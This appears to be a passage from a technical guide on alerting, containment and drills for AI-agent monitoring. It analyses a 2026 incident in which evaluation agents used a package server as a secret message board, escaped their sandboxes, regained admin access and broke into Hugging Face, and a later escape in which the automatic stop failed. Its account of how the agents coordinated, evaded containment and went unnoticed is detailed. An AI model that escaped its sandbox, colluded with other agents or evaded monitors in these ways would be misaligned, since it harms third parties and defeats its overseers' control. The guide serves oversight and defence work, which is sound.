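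Failing closed is cheaper when the harm the monitor would have prevented in an hour exceeds the cost of stopping work for that hour. The table uses invented amounts to compare a research run, in which agents write and execute code close to a company's own infrastructure, with a customer service that only answers billing questions.

| | Research run | Customer service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per hour of harm that the monitor would have prevented | 0.1% | 0.1% |
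| Size of that harm | $20 million | $500,000 |
| Expected cost per hour of failing open | $20,000 | $500 |
| Cost per hour of failing closed | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Fail-closed | Fail-open |

A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Failing closed would cost the research run about $3,600 a month and the customer service about $36,000. The research run can usually resume from a saved state, but customers who got no answer may have gone elsewhere.

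The table assumes that the monitor breaks by accident. If someone breaks it on purpose, the choice between failing open and failing closed also depends on who would benefit. In a research run, the most likely attacker is an agent, which could work unmonitored if the system failed open. For a customer-facing service, the attacker may be an outsider trying to cause an outage, and failing closed would cause one. These risks favor failing closed for research runs and failing open for customer-facing services, as do the costs in the table.

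Many customer services also let agents issue refunds or change accounts, which can do much more harm. Such a service can keep answering questions while the monitor is down but hold refunds and account changes until the monitor is working again. The company should record everything the agents do in the meantime, review it afterwards, and stop the whole service if the monitor stays down past a set time. Software also has to detect that the monitor is down, because a lack of alerts can mean either that the monitor has failed or that it has found no problems. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal, and the fallback should start when the signal stops.

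### Approving a restart

Restarting an agent too early can do as much harm as failing to stop it, so a person should approve restoration after any serious incident. After agents took over OpenAI's package server, the company rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within minutes of midnight on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the significance of the agents' message board.

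Agents can also use what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had stored in a readable part of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Before a restart, the approver therefore needs evidence that responders have fixed the original weakness and removed any accounts, files and credentials the agents created or stole.

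The approver should also check that the stop was complete. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the model family behind most of the attack were shut down. But OpenAI later identified another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on 29 July. A current list of every running copy would make missed copies easier to find.

Afterwards, OpenAI reviewed research workloads one at a time before letting them resume. It acknowledges that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It had already taken a similar approach with its long-running model, replaying past cases of misconduct with the new safeguards in place before restoring access to a limited group. Replaying old cases is a sensible minimum, but it can't show how the safeguards will handle a weakness that nobody has found yet.

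If a faulty rule pauses 2,000 agents and each review takes ten minutes, approving each release individually would take about 333 hours. Instead, a person should confirm that the rule was wrong and approve its withdrawal. The software can then release the agents in batches, starting with a small one, and keep an agent paused if another rule also stopped it.

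## What happened to the alerts in the AI incidents of 2026

Between late May and 20 July 2026, OpenAI's staff came across six warning signs about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for all of them and exact times for some, so readers can trace each sign to the decision made about it. OpenAI is describing its own failed response, and no outsider has published a check of that part of the report.

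The agents that carried out the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Their sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet.

### The warning signs in order

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What they concluded | What they stopped |
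| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent on a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI has not published this | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A port sweep in the research network | On-call responders | An evaluation was the source and could continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | An outage of the package server | Incident responders | Agents had administrator control of the server | The server and a number of evaluations |
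| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI's own data might be affected | Nothing |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the package server's accounts | Incident responders | An ExploitGym run was the source | ExploitGym runs, after five and a half hours |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Incident responders | The agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | All of ExploitGym, and the sandboxes' outbound network access |

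The trouble began in training runs on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Agents left similar notes and gradually came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May they had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI has not published which team noticed or whom that team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which services respond. The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They then advised that the run did not need to stop, and the technical report does not explain why. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, but nothing in the report indicates that the responders knew this.

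Eight days later, the agents' traffic had disabled the server. The responders found an administrator-level compromise, and a rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after they opened an incident. But they treated the problem as a compromised server and missed that agents were cooperating to get out of their sandboxes. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, although colleagues had identified it in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the report, adds that the rebuild also wiped the board. This removed the clearest sign of cooperation from the live system, though responders had preserved the old server's storage.

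OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the earliest runs they examined began at about 21:00 UTC. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06, about three hours later.

OpenAI's timeline contains no alerts from then until 19 July. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. An alert at OpenAI did not end the break-in either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including every leading coordinator of the attack, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

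The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether its own data had been affected. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets and gained full control of a machine that hosted the package server. In the early hours of the 20th, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The report's introduction dates the first containment to 20 July, but its list of events puts the first stops on the afternoon of the 19th.

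### Whether too many alerts caused the failure

OpenAI's account does not support alert fatigue as the explanation. On 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, people investigated the alert and reached a conclusion. In June they found the right facts but made the wrong decision. In early July they fixed the server without knowing what colleagues had seen in May and June. There was no alert during the break-in itself.

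That doesn't rule out overload. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its responders handled in those weeks, how long each one waited or how many others they dismissed. A responder with forty other alerts to read might well have advised against stopping the run just to close the case. OpenAI was still reviewing its "process and operating practices" when it published the report, so evidence of overload could still emerge.

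Thin staffing could also explain some of the five and a half hours, even if there was no flood of alerts. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, including the Independence Day weekend, and the 19 July alert came at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. This is speculation based on the dates and times, since OpenAI does not mention who was on duty.

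The June decision looks more like the earlier problem of correct alarms that seem to have a legitimate cause. A port sweep during a hacking test is easy to accept as part of the test, so the responders needed to compare the agents' behaviour with what the test allowed. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to one specified vulnerability in its target. Sweeping the network and exchanging messages with other agents were plainly outside that limit.

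OpenAI's own diagnosis is similar. Its technical report says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The report also says that the early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's blog post goes further and says they "should have".

### What grouping by the package server would have joined

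OpenAI has not described how it grouped alerts at the time, so what follows is inference. The signs from late May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all involved the package server. Grouping by run would probably have linked few of them, because the activity came from training runs in May and from several evaluation runs in June and July. Grouping by evaluation would have linked the three alerts from June and July but left out the sign from May.

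If the alerts had been grouped into a shared incident, responders on 5 July would have seen both the unauthorised administrator and a record of agents on unrelated tasks using the same server to talk to each other and reach the internet. They would then have asked why agents kept using this server, and rebuilding it to do the same job would have seemed a weak response.

However, the time limits in ordinary grouping software would have separated these signs. The gaps between them were about 32, 8 and 14 days, whereas the defaults described earlier are two or three hours and the longest limits are a few days. To group the signs, the software would have had to keep linking alerts for as long as the service was in use. It would also have had to link them by service rather than by machine, because the rebuild on 6 July replaced the server partway through.

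Grouping also could only have connected events that someone had recorded. If the team that noticed the message board in May discussed it in a chat and never filed it as an event, no grouping key would have included it. Giving staff a simple way to add observations to the alert system might have mattered more here than the choice of key.

### What a default pause would have stopped

This too is inference, and the answer differs for each sign.

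A pause in late May might have achieved the most, because the agents were still in training. The model behind most of the attack trained during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the server. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of that model's training runs. If a run continues after a warning, the model can therefore learn the behaviour as well as carry it out. Stopping that run would not have removed what the model had already learned.

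With a default pause on 27 June, the responders would have had to justify restarting the run, whereas in fact they only had to advise against stopping it. A pause would probably have prevented the outage a week later, which followed sustained activity by agents that already had administrator access. It is much less certain that it would have prevented the July break-in, because a pause without the right diagnosis only delays the next attempt. OpenAI did pause a number of evaluations after the outage, but agents were back on the internet through a different weakness about three hours after the restart.

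A rule that paused any sandbox on contact with the internet might have missed the crossing on 8 July, because the agents got the package server to make requests for them, and that server had legitimate reasons to connect. To catch it, the rule would have had to check where the server connected and react to anything other than an approved source of software. The refused connection on 9 July would have triggered a simpler rule, but pausing that one agent would have left the others running.

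An automatic pause would have been difficult to apply after the alert of 19 July, which concerned accounts on the package server. Responders only later connected the alert with ExploitGym, so a system acting at 12:03 could not have identified which run to pause. It could have suspended the accounts or cut off the server, but that would have interrupted every job that installed software from the server. Even after a 30-minute wait, this would have happened more than two hours before agents read the secrets, though the agents may have had other ways to reach them by then.

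### OpenAI's estimate of what it would catch now

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not test this retrospective estimate, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation and they did not see the technical report before publication.

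Their findings make it plausible. Agents often stated in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason. A monitor that read this reasoning would have had plenty to flag. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding tool Codex on a sample of these transcripts and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

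But OpenAI made its estimate knowing what to look for. For its investigation, the company improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and it does not make clear whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, the system's success on this incident is weak evidence that it would succeed on a different one.

"More than a day" is also a modest lead. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. A page exactly one day earlier would have come more than two days after agents had regained internet access. The lead may be much longer, since OpenAI does not say when the hypothetical page would have been sent or what activity would have triggered it.

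The estimate also lacks a false-alarm rate, and even true alerts could have overwhelmed the responders. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing one alert per agent would have taken nearly nine hours, and reviewing one per message would have taken about 198 hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had joined. Nobody has shown that responders were overloaded in the original failure. Extending the monitors to these evaluations fixes the missing alerts, but it could overload responders if the alerts aren't grouped.

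Paging someone would not have guaranteed a stop either, since the responders in June had already found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's newer rule is to pause unless staff can show that an alert is false. This addresses the weakness only if staff follow the rule.

### How outsiders read the case

Press coverage focused on the missed opportunities, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI staff had revealed the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference. Before then, on 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

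Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not judge how OpenAI handled its alerts. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although they say they disclosed any other removals important to their conclusions. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

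A commenter on the investigation's page on the LessWrong forum objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations. The criticism is fair as far as the alerts are concerned, because the investigation did not cover the responders' case notes from May, June and July, which would be the most useful evidence.

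### The September run and Anthropic's disclosure

In the September case described earlier, the monitors were quick but the automatic stop failed. TechSpot covered the case under the headline *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counted it as the second sandbox escape in three months.

| | July | September |
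| --- | --- | --- |
| From internet access to the first alert | 11.5 days | Within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the first stop | About 5.5 hours | About 2.5 hours |
| Who stopped it | Responders | Staff, after the automatic stop failed |

Detection was roughly a thousand times faster in September than in July, but the time from alert to stop fell by only a little more than half. The ratio is rough because the two cases involved different kinds of work and the July figure starts from the first internet access after the restart. Still, the slow part had moved from finding the problem to acting on it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI had based its safety case for the run partly on the assumption that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet. Monitoring did detect it, but as in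 June, someone looked at a true alert without stopping the run. 20 September was also a Sunday.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April, which allows a much rougher comparison. The roughly three months between the earliest breach and the announcement don't measure how long it took to detect or stop the breaches, because a company can do both long before it announces them. The dates are consistent with a monitor that raised no alert, an alert that someone dismissed, or a quick stop followed by a slow investigation. To distinguish these cases, outsiders need to know when the first forbidden action, the first alert and the stop occurred, and who or what ordered the stop.

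## Testing the arrangement and keeping it working

OpenAI didn't learn that its automatic stop could fail until a real incident, after a run had reached the internet. A company can find many such faults earlier by testing the arrangement in steps, starting with those that can't interrupt anyone's work.

### From old logs to live containment

The first step is to replay past logs through the new rules, in the order the events happened. Engineers can tune the rules on the first 70% of the period and test them on the remaining 30%, the kind of split that Ndichu and colleagues recommend for alert filters. A random split could put alerts from the same attack in both parts, which would make the results look too good. Replay is quick and will expose a grouping key that joins every alert into one incident, but it can't show how an agent would react to being stopped. Nobody stopped the agents in the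 logs, so one run may match a containment rule 20 times. Only the first match counts, because the rule would have stopped the agent there.

The second step is to run the rules on live events without letting them take effect. The software records which alerts it would have grouped, whom it would have paged and which runs it would have paused, while the old arrangement keeps protecting the company. People then judge the same cases without seeing the software's decisions, since they might otherwise agree with whatever it decided.

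Suppose the rules would have paused 400 runs in two weeks. Reviewers judge those runs mixed with 400 unflagged runs chosen at random, which takes 133 hours at ten minutes per run. If ten of the flagged runs are harmful, precision is 2.5%, well above the 0.4% break-even point for pausing in the earlier example. Measuring misses requires known test cases, because the unflagged sample is too small. Even if none of those 400 runs is harmful, the true share could be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 missed cases per million unflagged runs.

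The third step is to switch on a reversible action, such as pausing a run and saving its state, for perhaps 1% of runs chosen at random. The company can then compare these runs with the rest to see how much work is lost to the pauses. This can be slow. The invented company with a million runs a day would have about 100 alerts a day after cutting its false positives, so 1% of its runs would produce about one pause a day. After 30 pauses without a fault, the fault rate could still be 10%, and 99% of runs would have gone a month without protection. Pausing 300 harmless runs on purpose, with their owners' agreement, is quicker. These pauses test the stop and the restart, and the trial without effect tests whether the rule picks the right runs.

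The company should set the limits for widening before each stage begins, because people who have worked hard on a launch are easily satisfied with its results. It might move from 1% to 10% of runs, and then to all of them, if:

- at least 300 pauses in a row took effect within a minute
- every paused run could resume
- the share of justified stops stayed above the break-even point
- someone reviewed every stop within two hours.

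The team should also decide in advance which results would send a rule back a stage. A rule on a boundary that no agent should cross can skip the stages that cover only a small share of activity, since it has fewer ways to misfire and a delay could be very harmful.

### What to measure

Once the arrangement is live, the company needs several measures, because each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | What to count | How it misleads |
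| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision by rule | True alerts as a share of the rule's alerts | It falls when responders wrongly clear true alerts, and a rule that catches one rare disaster can look useless |
| Pages per shift | Pages each responder receives, including the busiest hour | The average hides bursts, and a broken monitor sends no pages |
| Time to acknowledge | Time from the page to the first response | A responder can acknowledge a page and then do nothing |
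| Time from first event to containment | Time from the first harmful action to a confirmed stop | It leaves out cases that nobody found |
| Merge errors | Wrongly joined pairs of alerts, and related pairs left apart, in a sample that people have grouped by hand | One incident with 600 alerts has 179,700 pairs, which swamp all the others |
| Needless stops | Stops of harmless work, with the hours lost | A two-minute pause counts the same as a ruined training run unless the company also records the hours |
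| Harmful cases missed | Missed test cases, and real cases that came to light some other way | Test cases may be easier than real ones |

Time to containment depends heavily on when measurement starts. In OpenAI's July incident, a team that measured from the alert would have left out the 11.5 days before it.

The number of alerts removed is a poor measure of success, although companies like to report it. Uetz and colleagues warn that a SOC that adopts risk-based alerting without systematically evaluating it could miss more true alerts.

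Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters by how much they shrink the queue at a fixed miss rate, meaning the share of true alerts removed. Suppose a team tests two filters on 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are true. Filter A removes 9,000 alerts, including 15 true ones, and filter B removes 7,000, including one true one. Counting only the alerts removed would favor filter A. But if the team allows one miss among the 50 true alerts, and filter A can remove at most 6,000 alerts within that limit, filter B is better.

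### Known test cases in the live stream

A company can measure misses by inserting harmful examples into the live stream and counting how many its rules and responders catch. Airports do this with threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test.

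Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

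The scores also predicted performance with real objects. In about 1,200 covert tests, screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint. A screener whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners did better on projected images than in covert tests, so a team that catches 90% of its test cases should expect to catch a smaller share of real ones.

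Few teams that monitor AI agents could test each person 100 times. A responder who reviews 40 alerts a day, 3% of them tests, would need about 83 working days to see 100 tests. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor produces six or seven alerts a day, so at the same 3% rate, one person reading all of them would need well over a year. A small team can pool its members' results instead. If the team catches 80 of 100 test cases, its true catch rate on such cases is probably between 71% and 87%.

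Tests might also help people find real threats by making threats seem less rare, but the evidence is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped them find more of the rare targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. If the same holds for reading transcripts, tests about stolen credentials will do little to help responders spot sabotaged code.

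Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport officers found threats more reliably in a set of bags that contained many threats, and that the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce missed rare targets, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The evidence therefore supports using tests to measure performance more strongly than using them to improve it.

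Feedback can do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who received feedback on every decision became more reluctant to report a rare target. One explanation is that the feedback kept confirming that no target was there. Giving responders feedback on test cases and misses discovered later is probably better than confirming every correct dismissal.

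Test results can also show whether accuracy falls during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, cites a study using projected images in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Keeping the tests realistic and affordable

If tests look unrealistic, people may learn to spot them instead of real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 test images, and 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat item seemed to pass through a solid object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it.

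The flaws had only a small effect on scores. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), estimated that poor alignment with the rest of the bag raised detection by 6.5 percentage points in the affected images, but by about 1.1 points overall. Schwaninger and Sterchi also worked on the reliability study, so much of this evidence comes from one research group.

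Familiarity with the tests may be a bigger problem. In Buser and colleagues' data, the average score rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, their results became harder to tell apart, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A company that monitors agents can likewise build new tests from past incidents, changing the names, files and wording, and ask responders which cases they recognised as tests.

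Tests also lengthen the queue. For a responder at 80% load with ten-minute reviews, adding 3% more alerts raises the mean wait from 40 to 47 minutes, and adding 10% raises it to 73. Inserting tests only in quiet hours would avoid this, but the company would learn nothing about how responders perform under pressure.

Testing at two points helps locate faults. A harmless test agent can try something forbidden, such as connecting to an outside address that the company owns, which tests the monitor, grouping, containment and responder together. The company can also put a finished alert with a realistic transcript straight into the queue, which tests only the responder. If responders catch the queued alerts but never receive those the test agent should trigger, the fault lies before the queue. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes plans for automated probers that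 regularly test its controls, and for tripwires based on deception, such as a decoy credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

Neither the monitor nor the responder should know which cases are tests. The company should keep the list of tests where agents can't read or change it, because an agent that could add itself to the list could pass off an attack as a test. The software should reveal a test once the responder has given a verdict, before anyone revokes a shared credential or contacts another company.

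The responder then needs to look at the rest of the incident again. Airport screeners have to inspect the bag again without the projected item, because they may otherwise assume the bag is safe. The company should also include known harmless cases, since someone who flags everything would catch every harmful test.

### Four drills

Test cases measure everyday performance but rarely put the whole arrangement under strain, so drills are needed to do that. The pass marks in the table are suggestions, and a company should tighten them if its agents can do serious harm within minutes.

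| Drill | How to run it | What passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A burst of related alerts | 200 test agents meet the same broken server and raise 600 alerts in ten minutes. One also copies a dummy credential, and an unrelated test alert arrives from elsewhere. | The burst causes one page, and the copied credential causes a second notice within five minutes. A responder opens the unrelated alert within 30 minutes. Every raw event stays on record. |
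| A page nobody answers | A test agent crosses a forbidden boundary, and nobody responds. In a second round, the responder acknowledges the page and does nothing more. | In both rounds, the system pages someone else and stops the agent by the deadline. The agent's model access and network traffic both end. |
| A broken monitor | An engineer shuts down the monitor for a set of test agents. In a second round, the monitor keeps running but returns unreadable answers. | The software detects the fault and pages someone within two minutes. High-risk runs stop, and customer services keep only their low-risk functions. |
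| A false stop | A faulty rule matches 50 test agents and cuts off their network access. | The rule stops at its limit of 20 agents. Someone who did not write it withdraws it and restores the agents within an hour, with no work lost. Agents that another rule has stopped stay paused. |

A page that nobody answers deserves the most attention, because in OpenAI's September case the run continued even after someone acknowledged an alert. During the drill, staff should check the test agent's actual traffic, not just the control panel.

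A drill also shows whether staff know which decisions they are allowed to make. OpenAI's staff did not know this in September. The technical report includes a plan to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve restoration, but staff who have never practised may still hesitate.

Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, when OpenAI's June and July alerts arrived. During a drill, a second responder has to handle real alerts, and one person who knows about the drill should be able to call it off. The company should repeat a drill after any major change to its models, sandboxes or paging software.

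### A monthly review

Suppose a company has one responder on duty at all times, working eight-hour shifts. In one 30-day month, or 90 shifts, its rules sent 3,240 pages, an average of 36 per shift. Each page took ten minutes to review, so the load was 75% and, by the earlier formula, a page waited 30 minutes on average. One rule, which fires when an agent reads a credentials file, sent 2,400 of the pages, of which 12 were true. The other rules sent 840, of which 42 were true.

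The noisy rule's precision was 0.5%, compared with 5% for the others. The earlier example set the thresholds at 0.4% for pausing and 3% for paging, so the noisy rule's precision is high enough to justify pausing runs but not paging anyone.

Reviewers read 100 of the rule's false pages and find that in 80 of them the user had asked the agent to read the file. Engineers add a check on what the task permits and replay the month's activity. The repaired rule raises 500 alerts, including 11 of the 12 true ones. It misses an agent that had permission to read the file but then copied it to an outside server.

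| Choice | Pages a month | Review hours a month | Mean wait for a page | Known true cases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the rule alone | 3,240 | 540 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Delete it | 840 | 140 | 2.4 minutes | 12 |
| Move it to batch review | 840 | 540 | 2.4 minutes | 0 |
| Repair it and keep paging | 1,340 | 223 | 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Repair it and move it to batch review | 840 | 223 | 2.4 minutes | 1 |

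The waits for batch review assume that the responder puts a batch aside when a page arrives.

The company should repair the rule and let it keep pausing runs immediately, but review its alerts in batches every two hours. Even after the repair, its precision is only 2.2%, too low to justify paging someone. Using the earlier values of $2,000 lost per needless pause and $500,000 of harm avoided per justified one, the old rule's pauses cost about $4.8 million and avoided $6 million of harm. The repaired rule's pauses would have cost just under $1 million and avoided $5.5 million. Compared with repairing the rule, deleting it would save another 83 review hours a month but miss 11 more harmful cases.

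Moving the rule to batch review takes minutes, so the company can do it immediately and repair the rule later. The engineers will base the repair on this month's alerts, so they should test it on new activity by running it alongside the old version for two weeks, without acting on its output, before switching over.

Deleting the rule would make sense if another rule caught the same cases, or if this one had found nothing. If none of its 2,400 alerts had been true, its precision could still be as high as 0.125%, but at that level even a pause would do more harm than it prevents.

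The 12 true cases are only those that responders recognised. If responders caught 75% of the test cases for this kind of alert, the real number was probably nearer 16. The case that the repaired rule misses needs a separate rule for credentials that leave the company's network. The company should add that case to its test set to check whether the new rule catches it.
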